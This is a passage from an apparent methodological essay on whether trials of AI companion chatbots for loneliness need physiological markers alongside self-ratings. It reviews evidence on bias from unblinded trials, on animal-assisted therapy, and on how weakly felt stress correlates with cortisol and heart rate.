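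Blood pressure does not have this role in loneliness. Doctors have good reasons to care about high blood pressure, but lowering it is not part of making someone less lonely. An AI companion that eased a user's loneliness but left their blood pressure unchanged would not have failed in the way the placebo inhaler did.

The closest counterpart to the patient's airways is the person's actual relationships: how many friends they have, how often they see them, and whether anyone would help in a crisis. These can get worse while the person feels better, just as airways can stay narrow while a patient feels relief. Relationships also matter apart from how they make a person feel, because friends can give practical help that a chatbot can't, such as a drive to hospital.

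But the comparison with lungs only partly holds. Outsiders can observe a person's relationships, but not how far these fall short of what the person wants. Two people who each see friends once a week may differ greatly in how lonely they are. A record of social contact can therefore show whether a user is withdrawing from other people, but not whether they are wrong about how lonely they feel. The asthma trial supports adding such a record more than it supports adding blood pressure measurements.

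### How much unblinded ratings exaggerate

Participants inevitably know whether they are using a chatbot or sitting on a waiting list. Medical researchers have tried to estimate how much such knowledge distorts self-ratings. Their two best-known estimates conflict, even though the Danish researcher Asbjørn Hróbjartsson worked on both.

The higher estimate comes from *Bias due to lack of patient blinding in clinical trials* (Hróbjartsson, Emanuelsson and colleagues, 2014), which covers 12 trials, with 3,869 patients, that randomly assigned people to blinded and unblinded versions of the same comparison. In the unblinded versions, the treatment looked better by an average of 0.56 standard deviations on patients' own reports. With that much bias, a treatment with a true effect of 0.5 standard deviations would look more than twice as effective in an unblinded trial.

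All 12 trials tested complementary medicine. Ten compared real acupuncture with no treatment and with a fake version that patients believed was another type of real acupuncture. Patients reported feeling better after fake acupuncture than after no treatment, by an average of 0.63. In the other two trials, of echinacea for colds and of healing at a distance, the average difference between fake treatment and no treatment was 0.17, and the margin of error included zero. Hróbjartsson and colleagues suggest that repeated close contact with a practitioner, and the needles themselves, may have raised acupuncture patients' expectations.

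The lower estimate comes from the MetaBLIND study, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), which compared separate blinded and unblinded trials of similar treatments. Across 132 trials with patient-reported outcomes, the ratio of odds ratios was 0.91, with a plausible range from 0.61 to 1.34. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a lower ratio means that unblinded trials gave more favourable results. By a standard conversion, 0.91 is an exaggeration of about 0.05 standard deviations, with a range from an exaggeration of 0.27 to an understatement of 0.16.

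MetaBLIND's range includes a worrying amount of bias but excludes an average as large as 0.56. Its method is weaker in one respect than that of the 2014 review, which relied on random assignment, because blinded and unblinded trials can differ in many other ways, such as how strictly researchers control the treatment. The treatments also differed, since two thirds of the pooled analyses in this part of MetaBLIND concerned drugs and only one concerned a psychological, behavioural or educational treatment. The result surprised Moustgaard and colleagues, who still recommend blinding wherever feasible.

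Later reviews have not resolved the conflict. Wang, Parpia and colleagues (2024), in *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials*, conclude that unblinded patients probably overstate benefits substantially, with a ratio of 0.36. This is probably the same evidence as in the 2014 review, because that review's 0.56 converts to 0.36 on the same scale, with an almost identical margin of error. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, reviewed 47 studies and found, with low certainty, a modest exaggeration when patients were not blinded.

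Unblinded ratings are not always inflated. In *Results from a blind and a non-blind randomised trial run in parallel*, Estonian researchers gave women hormone therapy in parallel blinded and unblinded trials. Symptoms and quality of life did not differ between the women who knew they were taking hormones and those who did not. *Investigating the impact of open label design on patient‐reported outcome results* examined 98 prostate cancer trials. Where the new treatment had improved clinical outcomes, patients also reported doing better in 16 of 19 blinded trials but only 15 of 36 unblinded ones. Inflated ratings would have produced the opposite pattern. However, the blinded and unblinded trials may have tested different kinds of treatment, and overall the study found no significant link between blinding and how well patients' reports matched the clinical results.

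The bias most plausibly depends on the treatment and the comparison. It seems small for many drugs and large when people receive repeated, personal attention and the comparison group gets nothing. A chatbot trial with a waiting list is closer to the acupuncture trials than to the drug trials, although no practitioner is present and people may expect less from software. The gain in positive mood from the Flourish app was 0.33, well within what expectation and attention seem to have produced with fake acupuncture.

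One reason to favour longer trials is that, in the 2014 review, the exaggeration averaged 0.59 for symptoms straight after treatment but 0.25 in the four trials with a later follow-up. A benefit that lasts for months, as Kai's did, is therefore somewhat harder to attribute to expectation, though four trials are weak evidence that the bias fades.

Unblinded trials have weak points besides self-ratings. Hróbjartsson and colleagues found that untreated patients who knew they were untreated were 79% more likely to drop out than patients on a placebo, and seemed more likely to seek other treatment. Students on a waiting list can open ChatGPT on their phones at any time. If many did, both self-ratings and bodily measurements would understate the chatbot's benefit.

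### The case for believing the person

People are a better authority on their own mood and loneliness than patients are on the state of their airways. If a woman told a researcher that she was desperately lonely, and her cortisol and blood pressure turned out to be normal, nobody would conclude that she was mistaken. She could have answered insincerely or misread the question, but if she understood it and answered honestly, no laboratory test is a more fundamental measure of her loneliness.

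This argument also changes how to treat the effects of expectation. Hróbjartsson and colleagues point out that placebo effects can be a bias or a benefit, depending on the purpose of the trial. A university that wants to know whether offering students a chatbot will make them feel better can reasonably count relief that comes from hope as a benefit, but a developer comparing two styles of reply has to treat it as a bias. The university should still care where the relief comes from if a one-sentence journal, which costs almost nothing, provides as much.

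Regulators already accept people's reports of how they feel. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2009 guidance on patient-reported outcomes supports using them for things the patient knows best. Drug companies win approval for antidepressants with rating scales such as the Hamilton depression scale, which no blood test has replaced. A clinician fills in the Hamilton scale after an interview, relying heavily on the patient's own account, and Moustgaard and colleagues gave it their highest score for subjectivity.

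Antidepressant trials usually have a placebo group, and neither the patients nor the clinicians are supposed to know who is taking the drug. Regulators therefore rely on a rating scale together with blinding, whereas chatbot trials usually have only the scale. *Navigating blinding challenges in complex intervention trials* acknowledges that self-ratings may be the only meaningful outcome for some treatments. It also cites FDA guidance that recommends combining them with outcomes rated by assessors who do not know which treatment people received.

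That second outcome does not have to be physiological. A blinded interviewer could ask the student about the past week and rate how isolated they seem. Blinding would keep the interviewer's hopes from influencing the rating, but the student could be as polite in an interview as on a questionnaire. A roommate who did not know which group the student was in could report how often the student went out, and would have no reason to overstate the chatbot's benefits.

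## How animal-assisted therapy studies combine self-ratings and physiological markers

The sceptic's fifth premise is that animal-assisted therapy shows the value of adding physiological markers, such as blood pressure and hormones, to self-ratings. Some researchers took physiological measurements almost from the start, because they were interested in heart disease rather than because critics doubted the questionnaires. When later studies used both kinds of measure, the two often gave conflicting results, and reviewers generally continued to trust the self-ratings.

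### From heart patients to hormones

Modern animal-assisted therapy grew out of a chance observation by the child psychologist Boris Levinson. He noticed that a withdrawn and usually silent child had started talking to Levinson's dog, Jingles (*The State of Animal-Assisted Interventions*). *The Health Benefits of Pets* (1987), the summary of a US National Institutes of Health workshop, reports that many case studies followed in the 1970s.

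Research on physical health began separately, with heart patients. In 1980, Friedmann, Katcher and colleagues, in *Animal Companions and One-Year Survival of Patients After Discharge*, reported on 92 people treated at a university hospital for a heart attack or angina. Within a year, 11 of the 39 patients without pets had died (28%), compared with 3 of the 53 pet owners (6%). Dog owners might have survived because they were fit enough to walk a dog, so the researchers also looked at the ten patients who owned only other kinds of pet and found that all ten were alive. *Canine-Assisted Interventions in Hospitals* credits this study with launching research on pets and the heart.

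Friedmann and colleagues measured survival, an objective outcome that patients can't exaggerate to please a researcher. But they studied pet ownership, not therapy, and the pets were not assigned at random. They acknowledged that owners might differ from other people in personality or social circumstances. The severity of a patient's illness explained 21% of the variation in survival, and pet ownership added only 2.5 percentage points.

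The patients had also completed a mood checklist in hospital, and owners and non-owners did not differ in tension, anxiety, depression or fatigue. This study, one of the first to include both kinds of measure, therefore found a difference in a bodily outcome but not in the self-ratings, the reverse of the result for placebo inhalers in the asthma trial.

Later evidence on pets and survival is mixed. *The Benefit of Pets and Animal-Assisted Therapy* describes a trial of heart drugs in which dog owners were less likely to die within a year than participants without dogs, including those with other pets. But according to *Exploring the differences between pet and non-pet owners*, some studies of adults recovering from illness have found that pet owners do worse.

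In 1980, Friedmann and colleagues had no information on how stroking an animal affects a person's body, but they soon began to collect some. Friedmann, Katcher and Thomas reported in 1983 that 38 children had lower blood pressure when a friendly dog was in the room, both at rest and while reading aloud. The dog made more difference if it was there from the beginning than if it came in halfway through. The researchers speculated that the dog made the experimenter and the situation seem less threatening, but blood pressure readings could not test whether the children felt that way.

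By 1987 researchers were using self-ratings and physiological markers in the same experiment. Wilson (1987), in *Physiological responses of college students to a pet*, recorded blood pressure, heart rate and scores on the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory while students read aloud, read quietly or spent time with an unfamiliar dog. That year, the NIH workshop listed people's physiological and psychological responses to animals as one of the field's four main research areas.

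Researchers began measuring hormones later. *Effect of Dog-Assisted Interventions on Stress Biomarkers*, a review of single sessions with a dog, cites a 2001 study by Odendaal as some of the first biological evidence for a bond between people and dogs. In that study, oxytocin rose in both owners and dogs when the owners petted their dogs. According to *Dogs Supporting Human Health and Well-Being*, researchers have since measured other substances linked to friendly contact, including beta-endorphins, prolactin and dopamine. A 2012 review, *Psychosocial and Psychophysiological Effects of Human-Animal Interactions*, proposed that oxytocin underlies most of the benefits of contact with animals.

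The early researchers wanted to know whether animals protect the heart, so blood pressure was an obvious thing to measure. Physiological markers were therefore not added later to make up for discredited questionnaires.

Measuring both self-ratings and physiological markers has not become standard practice. According to *Effect of Dog-Assisted Interventions on Stress Biomarkers*, most studies of dogs and stress have relied on self-ratings or observed behaviour. *Human–Animal Interaction and Perinatal Mental Health* calls the use of biological measures in this field "underdeveloped". Researchers who study animal-assisted therapy are still urging one another to add physiological markers, much as the sceptic urges chatbot researchers to do.

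### What the 2026 guidance asks for

Shoesmith and colleagues' guidance on dog-assisted trials suggests physiological markers as one option but does not require them. A sceptic of self-ratings can cite its reason for suggesting them, which is that participants can't be blinded to a dog.

Shoesmith and colleagues added 69 items to two standard checklists, one for planning a trial and one for reporting it. They developed the items by reviewing earlier trials, surveying experts in three rounds and holding workshops. Under the item on blinding, researchers should justify any outcome measure that depends on people who know who received the therapy. The explanation of that item gives three examples of how to limit bias: adding markers such as heart rate variability or cortisol, giving evaluators strict rules to follow, or bringing in assessors who played no part in the sessions. Because physiological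 markers are only one of these options, a trial could satisfy the item without them.

Another item is to choose outcomes that fit how the therapy is supposed to work. If the aim is to reduce anxiety, Shoesmith and colleagues suggest anxiety questionnaires or markers such as cortisol. If the aim is to improve social interaction, they suggest recording how often and how well people interact.

One of the trials quoted in the guidance shows that using a physiological marker can provide little blinding. The researchers measured cortisol in the saliva of patients living in a psychiatric unit. The laboratory technicians knew the patients only by number, so they could not bias the results towards the therapy. But the patients knew whether they had spent the past weeks with a dog, and their hopes could still have affected their cortisol. A single neuropsychologist carried out all the assessments,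 and the researcher who collected the saliva also guided the dogs during sessions.

Another trial, in a hospital emergency department, supplemented self-ratings with physicians' ratings instead of a physiological marker. Patients rated their anxiety, pain and depression from 0 to 10. Physicians who had not seen these answers rated the same patients on the same scales before the dog's visit. Dog handlers also wrote notes on what patients said and did before, during and after the visit. The physicians' ratings can show whether a patient uses the scale unusually, but they can't show whether the dog helped because they were made before the visit.

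### What five reviews found

Five reviews cover most of the evidence from studies that used physiological markers. Ein, Li and Vickers (2018), in *The effect of pet therapy on the physiological and subjective stress response*, pooled results from 1,310 people in 28 articles. Gandenberger and colleagues reviewed 18 studies that measured hormones or other molecules in people who spent time with dogs. Huber, Klug and colleagues (2022), in *Animal-Assisted Interventions Improve Mental, But Not Cognitive or Physiological Health Outcomes*, covered 35 randomised trials with university and college students. These trials tested visits rather than therapy, and almost all used dogs. Half of the sessions lasted 15 minutes or less.

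*Effect of Dog-Assisted Interventions on Stress Biomarkers* covers 26 studies with 1,829 people. *The neural and physiological mechanisms of Animal-Assisted Interventions (AAI)* (Ehrlich and Peled-Avron, 2026), the most recent review, includes 27 studies of physiological markers and seven brain-imaging studies. Some trials appear in more than one review, so agreement between the reviews is weaker evidence than it seems.

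| Review | Self-rated stress or anxiety | Heart rate | Blood pressure | Cortisol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ein and colleagues | Fell | Fell | No significant change | Not included |
| Gandenberger and colleagues | Result differed from the molecular marker in half the studies | Result differed from cortisol in 5 of 9 studies | Result similar to cortisol in 3 of 5 studies | Usually lower with a dog if researchers sampled late enough |
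| Huber and colleagues | Fell | No effect in most trials | Too inconsistent to average | Small to medium fall in four trials |
| *Effect of Dog-Assisted Interventions on Stress Biomarkers* | Not reviewed systematically | Mixed, with some rises | Mixed | Most robust evidence of any marker |
| Ehrlich and Peled-Avron | Not the focus | Inconsistent | Inconsistent | Fell in 64.3% of studies |

Self-ratings of momentary stress improved most consistently. Huber and colleagues estimate that most reductions in the seven student trials that measured it were between 0.5 and 0.8 standard deviations, a medium to large effect. They read these rough figures off a chart based on each trial's size and p-value.

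The effect on longer-lasting stress was weaker. The average reduction was 0.23, with a margin of error from a reduction of 0.57 to an increase of 0.11, so there may have been no benefit. Similarly, trials of AI companions show clearer relief straight after a session than weeks later.

The two reviews that looked for an overall effect on heart rate disagree, perhaps because they used different methods. In the earlier review, Ein and colleagues compared people before and after they spent time with an animal, and found that heart rate fell. Huber and colleagues compared students who had a dog with students who did not, and most of the eight trials that measured heart rate found no effect. Some of the fall in the earlier review may therefore be due to sitting down, since someone who walks into a room and sits for fifteen minutes will often have a slower heartbeat at the end, with or without a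 dog.

Another possible explanation, according to Huber and colleagues, is that stress overwhelmed any calming effect of the dog. Most of the trials that recorded heart rate also gave students something stressful to do, such as a timed maths task. Huber and colleagues add that young, healthy people may have less room for improvement than patients do.

Blood pressure, the marker the sceptic asks for, has some of the weakest evidence of an effect. Ein and colleagues found no significant change after contact with an animal. Huber and colleagues had three trials similar enough to combine, but the results differed so much in size and direction that they chose not to average them. Researchers measured blood pressure on the upper arm in some trials and on the wrist or finger in others, and the students' posture and movement also varied.

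Cortisol has the best record of the markers, but the evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. Ehrlich and Peled-Avron's review includes only 27 studies of bodily markers, so its 64.3% figure for cortisol must mean 9 studies out of 14. They also report that oxytocin in saliva rose in 60% of studies. These counts don't show how large the changes were, and they weight small and large studies equally.

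Cortisol falls over the course of the day, so a sample taken after a morning dog visit may be lower than one taken before it even if the dog had no effect. A comparison group sampled at the same hours solves this problem, but only three of the studies Gandenberger and colleagues reviewed mentioned time of day as part of their design.

Some participants have little stress for a dog to relieve. *Effect of Dog-Assisted Interventions on Stress Biomarkers* describes a trial with children in hospital whose cortisol was within the normal range before the dog arrived. Their cortisol did not fall significantly afterwards, and the researchers suspected it had little room to fall. Questionnaire scores can also have little room to improve, as in the UBC trial, where most students were not very lonely to begin with.

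### When researchers took the saliva sample

Gandenberger and colleagues found that cortisol results depended heavily on timing. Six studies took samples only within 30 minutes of the end of the session, and one found a significant change. Ten studies took a sample at least 30 minutes after the session, and eight found significantly lower cortisol with a dog. If timing made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 3 or 4% of the time.

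The one early-sampling study that found a change fits the explanation. Its session lasted 70 minutes, far longer than a typical visit, so cortisol had time to respond before the session ended.

Gandenberger and colleagues noticed the pattern only after the results were in, and the studies differed in more than timing. Researchers who planned the timing carefully may have taken more care with other things too. Still, the pattern is what we would expect from the biology, which is awkward for the sceptic.

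Suppose a researcher brings a dog to a ward for 15 minutes, and the patients say they feel much calmer. The researcher takes saliva samples as the dog leaves and finds no change in cortisol. Samples taken half an hour later might have shown a clear drop. A sceptic who concluded from the first samples that the patients were being polite or fooling themselves could therefore be rejecting accurate self-ratings because the saliva was collected too early.

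Two teams in the review blamed their null results on not sampling cortisol 45 minutes after the session. Most of the others did not report when they took their samples, so a reader can't tell whether unchanged cortisol means that the dog had no effect or that the researchers sampled at the wrong time to detect one.

### How often the measures disagreed

Gandenberger and colleagues found that half of the studies measuring both self-rated stress and a molecular marker had different results on the two. Often only cortisol or only self-rated stress improved. Both improved in only four studies. The fifth premise would be better supported if markers regularly confirmed self-ratings.

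Results also differed between physiological markers. Of the nine studies that measured both cortisol and heart rate, five found substantially different results for the two, about the same rate of disagreement as between markers and self-ratings. This is partly because the measures respond to different things and at different speeds. Anyone who wants to use a marker to determine whether a self-rating is right must therefore first decide which marker to rely on.

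The direction of a change can be equally hard to interpret. *Effect of Dog-Assisted Interventions on Stress Biomarkers* cites one study in which army veterans had a lower heart rate half an hour after spending time with a dog, and another in which children's heart rate rose while they were with a dog. The children's heart rate may have risen because they were excited.

The same review lists two significant effects on immunoglobulin A, an antibody found in saliva. In one study, dogs raised it in students who were about to take exams. In the other, it was lower in children who had a dog with them during a forensic interview about suspected sexual abuse than in children who had a standard interview. There may be good biological reasons for a helpful dog to have opposite effects in these two settings, but unless researchers name the expected direction in advance, they can interpret almost any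 change as a benefit.

Adding physiological markers to questionnaires also creates more chances of getting a significant result by chance, as the many outcomes in the Flourish trial did. Each of the 18 human studies in Gandenberger and colleagues' review found a significant benefit on at least one measure of stress. If a researcher tests five unrelated measures of a useless treatment at the usual threshold of 0.05, at least one will show a significant difference about 23% of the time. Chance of this kind can't explain why all 18 studies found a benefit, but researchers may also have been less likely to publish studies in which nothing changed.

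### Calmer than what?

An objective marker can still give misleading results if the comparison is poor. The early blood pressure experiments show this, because different researchers compared dogs with different things.

*Cardiovascular effects of human-pet dog interactions* (1988) reports an experiment with 60 undergraduates. Their blood pressure was lowest while they petted a dog, higher while they talked to the dog, and highest while they talked to the experimenter, which suggests that dogs are soothing.

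Dogs look less special when compared with a book. *Physiological effects of human/companion animal bonding*, from 1984, found that people's blood pressure fell when they petted a dog they had a bond with, much as it does during quiet reading. It also rose when that dog first came into the room. Wilson found that quiet reading and an unfamiliar dog both slightly lowered students' blood pressure, heart rate and anxiety from their starting levels, and that reading lowered them slightly more. The equipment worked equally well in all these experiments, but whether the dog had a special effect depended on what the people without a dog were doing.

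Other researchers compared dogs with human company. In *Presence of human friends and pet dogs as moderators of autonomic responses*, women performed stressful tasks, and their bodies reacted less when their pet dog was present than in the other conditions, including when a friend was there. The paper suggests that people feel judged by a friend but not by a dog.

*The Benefit of Pets and Animal-Assisted Therapy* describes a stronger comparison, in 76 people with heart failure. One group had a 12-minute visit from a dog, another a 12-minute visit from a person, and the third no visit. Those visited by the dog had lower pressure in the blood vessels of the lungs and less adrenaline in their blood. Including a group with human visitors can help separate the effect of the dog from the effect of having any visitor.

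Only three of the 26 studies in *Effect of Dog-Assisted Interventions on Stress Biomarkers* included a comparison with another therapy, such as art, music or relaxation. In one of them, cortisol fell after both art therapy and time with a dog, but only the people who had seen the dog reported less stress by the end of their shift. They may have exaggerated because they liked the dog, but it is just as possible that the dog improved their mood in a way that cortisol doesn't register. Using both measures doesn't show which explanation is right.

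In another of the three, heart rate and blood pressure fell less with a dog than with relaxation. This may not mean that the dog was the worse treatment. The review points out that the dog may have been pleasantly stimulating, in which case a lower heart rate was the wrong thing to look for.

Most of the student trials avoided such difficulties because they compared the dog with no treatment. Huber and colleagues found that 27 of the 35 trials had an untreated group. The reductions in momentary stress of 0.5 to 0.8 are therefore hard to attribute to the dog. Fake acupuncture had a similar advantage over no treatment in patients' own ratings. Much of what the students reported might be explained by a cheerful break from studying, with a volunteer to talk to and the promise that it would help.

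Measuring cortisol in such a trial would not show whether the dog caused the students' gains, because the break, the volunteer or the students' expectations could also lower cortisol. Adding a group that spent the same 15 minutes with the volunteer but no dog would help separate the dog's effect from the effects of the break and the volunteer, even if the trial used only a questionnaire.

The psychiatric unit trial that measured cortisol also had a carefully matched comparison group. Patients who did not have sessions with a dog joined art therapy, group sports, gymnastics or a programme of mental stimulation. Like the dog sessions, these took place away from the ward in small groups, for an hour twice a week, with a mental health professional present. The researchers kept everything except the activity the same as far as they could.

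Shoesmith and colleagues also suggest robotic animals or cuddly toys as substitutes for the dog. These can match the novelty of the session, and a toy can match some of the touching. They match expectations less well, because people given a plush dog know they have missed out on the real one. Researchers have often matched the therapy, exercise or company that goes with an animal, but have seldom tried to match what participants expect.

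The guidance quotes one experiment that set out to test how much the explanation given for a treatment matters to its effect on pain. The researchers planned to compare a dog treatment with a placebo treatment and with no treatment. They predicted that both treatments would make people tolerate more heat and find it less unpleasant. This design can test whether the dog has an effect beyond that of a plausible explanation, which neither blood pressure readings nor questionnaires can do on their own.

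### What the markers added

Physiological markers have given researchers some evidence of how contact with animals might work. Ehrlich and Peled-Avron report that brain imaging studies found stronger connections between regions involved in controlling emotion, and in circuits involved in reward. These changes accompanied improvements in symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), post-traumatic stress disorder and internet gaming disorder, a link that questionnaires alone could not have shown. The finding is preliminary because it rests on only seven imaging studies, and Ehrlich and Peled-Avron call for larger randomised trials to establish cause and effect.

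The markers also show when the body responds, which is useful for planning a study. The cortisol results show that a response can appear after the session has ended. Blood pressure rises when a familiar dog enters the room, so excitement may come before calm.

Physiological markers have been much less useful for deciding whether the therapy helps. When the markers failed to improve, reviewers did not conclude that the self-ratings were wrong. Huber and colleagues found no clear physiological benefit but still called animal visits a good option for improving students' mental health. They attributed the missing effects to unreliable blood pressure readings, stressful tasks and healthy participants. Ein and colleagues found no change in blood pressure and still concluded that pet therapy can be effective against stress.

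These explanations are reasonable, and some are probably right. But reviewers offered them after seeing the results, and nobody was likely to look for similar explanations when a marker improved. A marker can check the self-ratings only if researchers say beforehand which reading, at what time, would count against the therapy. Otherwise, they can attribute unfavorable readings to measurement problems while still counting favorable ones as support for the self-ratings.

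The fifth premise therefore holds only in a weak form. Animal-assisted therapy studies show that researchers can learn from combining self-ratings with physiological markers, but not that the combination gives a clearer answer about benefit than self-ratings with a good comparison group would.

The 1987 NIH workshop noted in its report that animals can change heart rate and blood pressure in the short term, but asked for evidence that the changes are large enough and last long enough to matter for health. That question is also still open. In 28 of the 35 student trials, participants had a single session, and follow-up was generally lacking. *The Role of Oxytocin and Cortisol as Biomarkers of Efficacy*, a 2026 review, found that studies of people with depression differed too much in their animals, length and laboratory methods for their results to be combined.

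*Effect of Dog-Assisted Interventions on Stress Biomarkers* concludes that cortisol, heart rate and blood pressure are promising markers, but that more data are needed on whether they are valid and how they relate to self-rated stress. Researchers in this field have taken bodily measurements for more than 40 years and still use self-ratings to check the markers.

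## What a physiological marker can and cannot confirm

The sceptic wants a blood pressure reading because it is objective, but "objective" can mean three things. It can mean that an instrument records the result, so it doesn't depend on anyone's answer or opinion. It can also mean that the person's hopes and beliefs don't affect the result, or that the sensor reading is a valid measure of what the researchers want to know.

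An accurate instrument can still produce a reading that is affected by the patient's expectations and is a poor guide to what the doctor wants to know. Some patients have high blood pressure only at the doctor's surgery, because being examined makes them nervous. The cuff measures their blood pressure correctly, but their expectations have raised it, so the reading doesn't show the doctor what it is at home.

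The sceptic's third premise is that physiological markers escape the bias in self-ratings, which is true only if expectation does not affect the markers. The fourth is that markers track the same benefit as self-ratings, which is true only if they are valid measures of that benefit. Measuring a marker by machine does not establish either premise.

### Whether expectation can change a marker

The third premise is right about politeness, since a student can't lower their cortisol to please the researchers. Expectation is harder to rule out because it may change a student's physiology as well as their self-rating.

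For *The impact of canine-assisted intervention on stress reduction among university students*, Yotanyamaneewong, Junla and colleagues (2025) recruited 122 students with moderate to high stress at Chiang Mai University in Thailand. They took measurements when the students arrived and again after a 15-minute rest, by which time the students had learned the dogs' names and personalities. Each student then spent 15 minutes with a dog before the final measurements.

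| Average | On arrival | After the rest, before the dog | After the dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated stress (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 3.73 | 2.66 |
| Pulse (beats per minute) | 82.2 | 79.2 | 78.6 |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 116 | 113 | 113 |
| Cortisol in saliva (ng/ml) | 6.08 | Not measured | 5.12 |

Yotanyamaneewong and colleagues state in their abstract that expecting to meet a dog reduced self-rated stress, pulse and cortisol. In their results, however, only self-rated stress fell significantly before the dog arrived. The fall in pulse was not significant (p = 0.104), and nobody collected saliva to measure cortisol at that point. The study also had no control group, so the students may have felt better because they had sat down for 15 minutes.

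The study shows how easily researchers could credit a dog with a change that began before the visit. Pulse and cortisol were both significantly lower after the dog visit than on arrival. But the average pulse fell by 3.6 beats per minute overall, and 3.0 of that drop came before the visit began. Because cortisol responds slowly, a sample taken after 15 minutes with a dog probably reflects the rest period more than the dog.

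Placebo trials provide better evidence about the effects of expectation. *Evidence for placebo effects on physical but not on biochemical outcome parameters* (Meissner, Distel and Mitzdorf, 2007) examined trials in patients with stable physical illnesses. Physical measures, such as blood pressure and lung function, improved on placebo by an average of 0.34 standard deviations. Biochemical measures, such as cholesterol and cortisol, hardly changed (0.03).

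Those figures are changes from the start of each trial, so they may include ordinary ups and downs. But in a second set of 26 trials, which compared placebo with no treatment, physical measures still improved by 0.22. Biochemical measures got slightly worse, though only six trials included them. Meissner and colleagues suggest that patients can sense changes in, for example, their breathing, and that feeling relief reinforces whatever the body has just done. This explanation would not apply to cholesterol, because patients cannot feel it fall.

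Expectation therefore seems able to change blood pressure, the marker the sceptic asked for. The pattern has exceptions in both directions. In the asthma trial, placebo inhalers improved lung function no more than no treatment did. Yotanyamaneewong and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Salzmann and colleagues that found lower cortisol after stress when researchers had first tried to change people's expectations or distracted them.

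Sometimes a belief changes what people report without a detectable change in the body. In *Effects of bogus genetic feedback on subjective and physiological responses*, Vogel, Barthel and colleagues (2026) gave 76 people false genetic test results before they took the Trier Social Stress Test. In this standard laboratory procedure, participants give a five-minute speech and do five minutes of mental arithmetic in front of unresponsive judges.

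Researchers told one group that their genes made them prone to stress and to larger rises in stress hormones and heart rate. Two comparison groups were told that they were not prone to stress, and one of these was warned about diabetes instead. The first group was more worried and restless than the others, but its cortisol and cardiovascular responses did not differ significantly. With about 25 people per group, the experiment could have missed a small effect on the body.

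Sceptics worry about cases like this, where a marker could show that only the self-ratings had changed. But Vogel and colleagues also cite an earlier study of people who believed they carried a genetic risk of obesity. Their bodies responded to exercise in line with that belief, and in some cases the belief had a larger effect than the gene. Markers exclude polite answers, but they can still reflect expectation, depending on the marker and on what people believe.

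### What the markers respond to

Most of the markers measure arousal or effort, not whether a feeling is pleasant. A user's heart might beat faster because a chatbot made them laugh or because it upset them.

Vaessen, Rintala and colleagues (2021) point out in *The association between self-reported stress and cardiovascular measures in daily life* that blood pressure, heart rate, heart rate variability and skin conductance are not specific to stress. They argue that without the person's own account, nobody can be certain that a change in one of these measures reflects stress. On this view, researchers who use physiological markers still need self-ratings to interpret them.

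Posture alone can have a large effect on heart rate. In *Multimodal stress assessment*, Ringgold, Burkhardt and colleagues had 105 people take the Trier stress test and a friendly version of it on consecutive days. Half of them stood and half sat. Heart rate was higher in the stressful version than in the friendly one, and the difference between standing and sitting was about four fifths as large. People who stood also had higher cortisol levels. The researchers suggest that standing before a seated panel may have felt more threatening, in which case posture affected cortisol partly through stress.

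A marker can also respond to stress without showing how severe it is. Armario, Labad and Nadal, in *Focusing attention on biological markers of acute stressor intensity*, conclude that most physiological changes caused by emotional stress do not reflect its intensity. This makes it hard to use most of these changes to tell whether a chatbot has made a user somewhat less stressed.

### How closely felt and bodily stress agree

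People's ratings of their own stress usually correlate only weakly with their bodily reactions, which suggests that a self-rating and a physiological marker don't measure the same thing. Campbell and Ehlert (2012), in *Acute psychosocial stress*, reviewed 49 studies that used the Trier test and compared felt stress with bodily responses. Only about a quarter found a significant correlation between felt stress and cortisol.

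Counting significant results can make a link look weaker than it is, because small studies often miss a real correlation. But newer studies that report the size of the correlation also find it modest. Ringgold and colleagues found a correlation of 0.26 between self-rated stress and the rise in cortisol, so one accounts for about 7% of the variation in the other. Correlations between self-rated stress and heart rate ranged from 0.15 to 0.20 and were not significant. *Adverse Childhood Experiences Underlie Race‐Related Differences in Neural Reactivity to Stress*, a 2026 study that used a different stress test, found that ratings correlated at 0.29 with heart rate and 0.19 with skin conductance, but not significantly with cortisol.

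A marker can respond to stress even if it correlates only weakly with self-ratings across people. *Multi-systemic evaluation of biological and emotional responses* (Man, Shao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 61 studies of the Trier test and found that cortisol and negative mood were the most sensitive measures of the stress it causes. But the evidence that bodily and emotional responses go together was mixed. Most people feel worse during the test, and cortisol usually rises on average, but the people who feel worst are not reliably the ones whose cortisol rises most. A marker can therefore help show that a situation is stressful for a group but be almost useless for checking one student's self-rating.

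Cortisol sometimes fails to show a stress response even in a group average. In *Virtual stress testing*, 24 people took the Trier test in virtual reality. Their heart rate and self-rated stress rose, but their average cortisol did not, and only 11 of them had a clear cortisol response. In *Acute stress impairs attentional control and emotional processing in social anxiety*, a 2026 experiment with 40 people in each group, the stress-test group reported more stress than the control group immediately afterwards, but their cortisol did not differ. These results probably don't mean that the participants only imagined feeling stressed.

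The link between self-rated stress and bodily measures is no stronger in daily life. Vaessen and colleagues reviewed 36 studies in which people rated their stress several times a day while monitors recorded their heart rate, heart rate variability or blood pressure. Of 135 analyses, 35% found the expected link, even counting results that narrowly missed significance. *Real-Time Stress Experiences and Physiological and Psychological Responses Among LGBTQ+ Young Adults* cites another review, by Weber and colleagues, in which only about half of 104 studies linked everyday stress to a bodily response.

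Self-rated stress may not track cortisol even when the cortisol is measured in hair to capture longer-lasting stress. In *Association between chronic stress and the epigenome*, a nine-week study of 69 people, average daily stress ratings correlated at 0.57 with the Perceived Stress Scale but not significantly with hair cortisol. *Prognostic value of activity patterns and stress measures for persistent pain*, a 2025 study of people with neck pain, also found mostly negligible correlations between cortisol and stress questionnaires, and the largest of the six was 0.23.

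Researchers have tested the link more directly by using drugs to block the body's reaction to stress. Ali, Nitschke and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the endocrine and autonomic stress systems does not impact the emotional stress experience*, gave 22 people dexamethasone, which suppresses cortisol, and propranolol, which slows the heart, and gave another 24 people placebos. During a stress test, heart rate and stress hormones did not rise in the drug group, yet that group felt about as stressed as the placebo group.

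*Systematic manipulations of the biological stress systems result in sex-specific compensatory stress responses* (Ali, Nitschke and colleagues, 2020) complicates that result. In this experiment, which suppressed only one of the two stress systems at a time, women's mood worsened under stress, while men's did not change significantly. The body's reaction therefore seems to affect how some people feel, but suppressing it does not reliably make them feel better.

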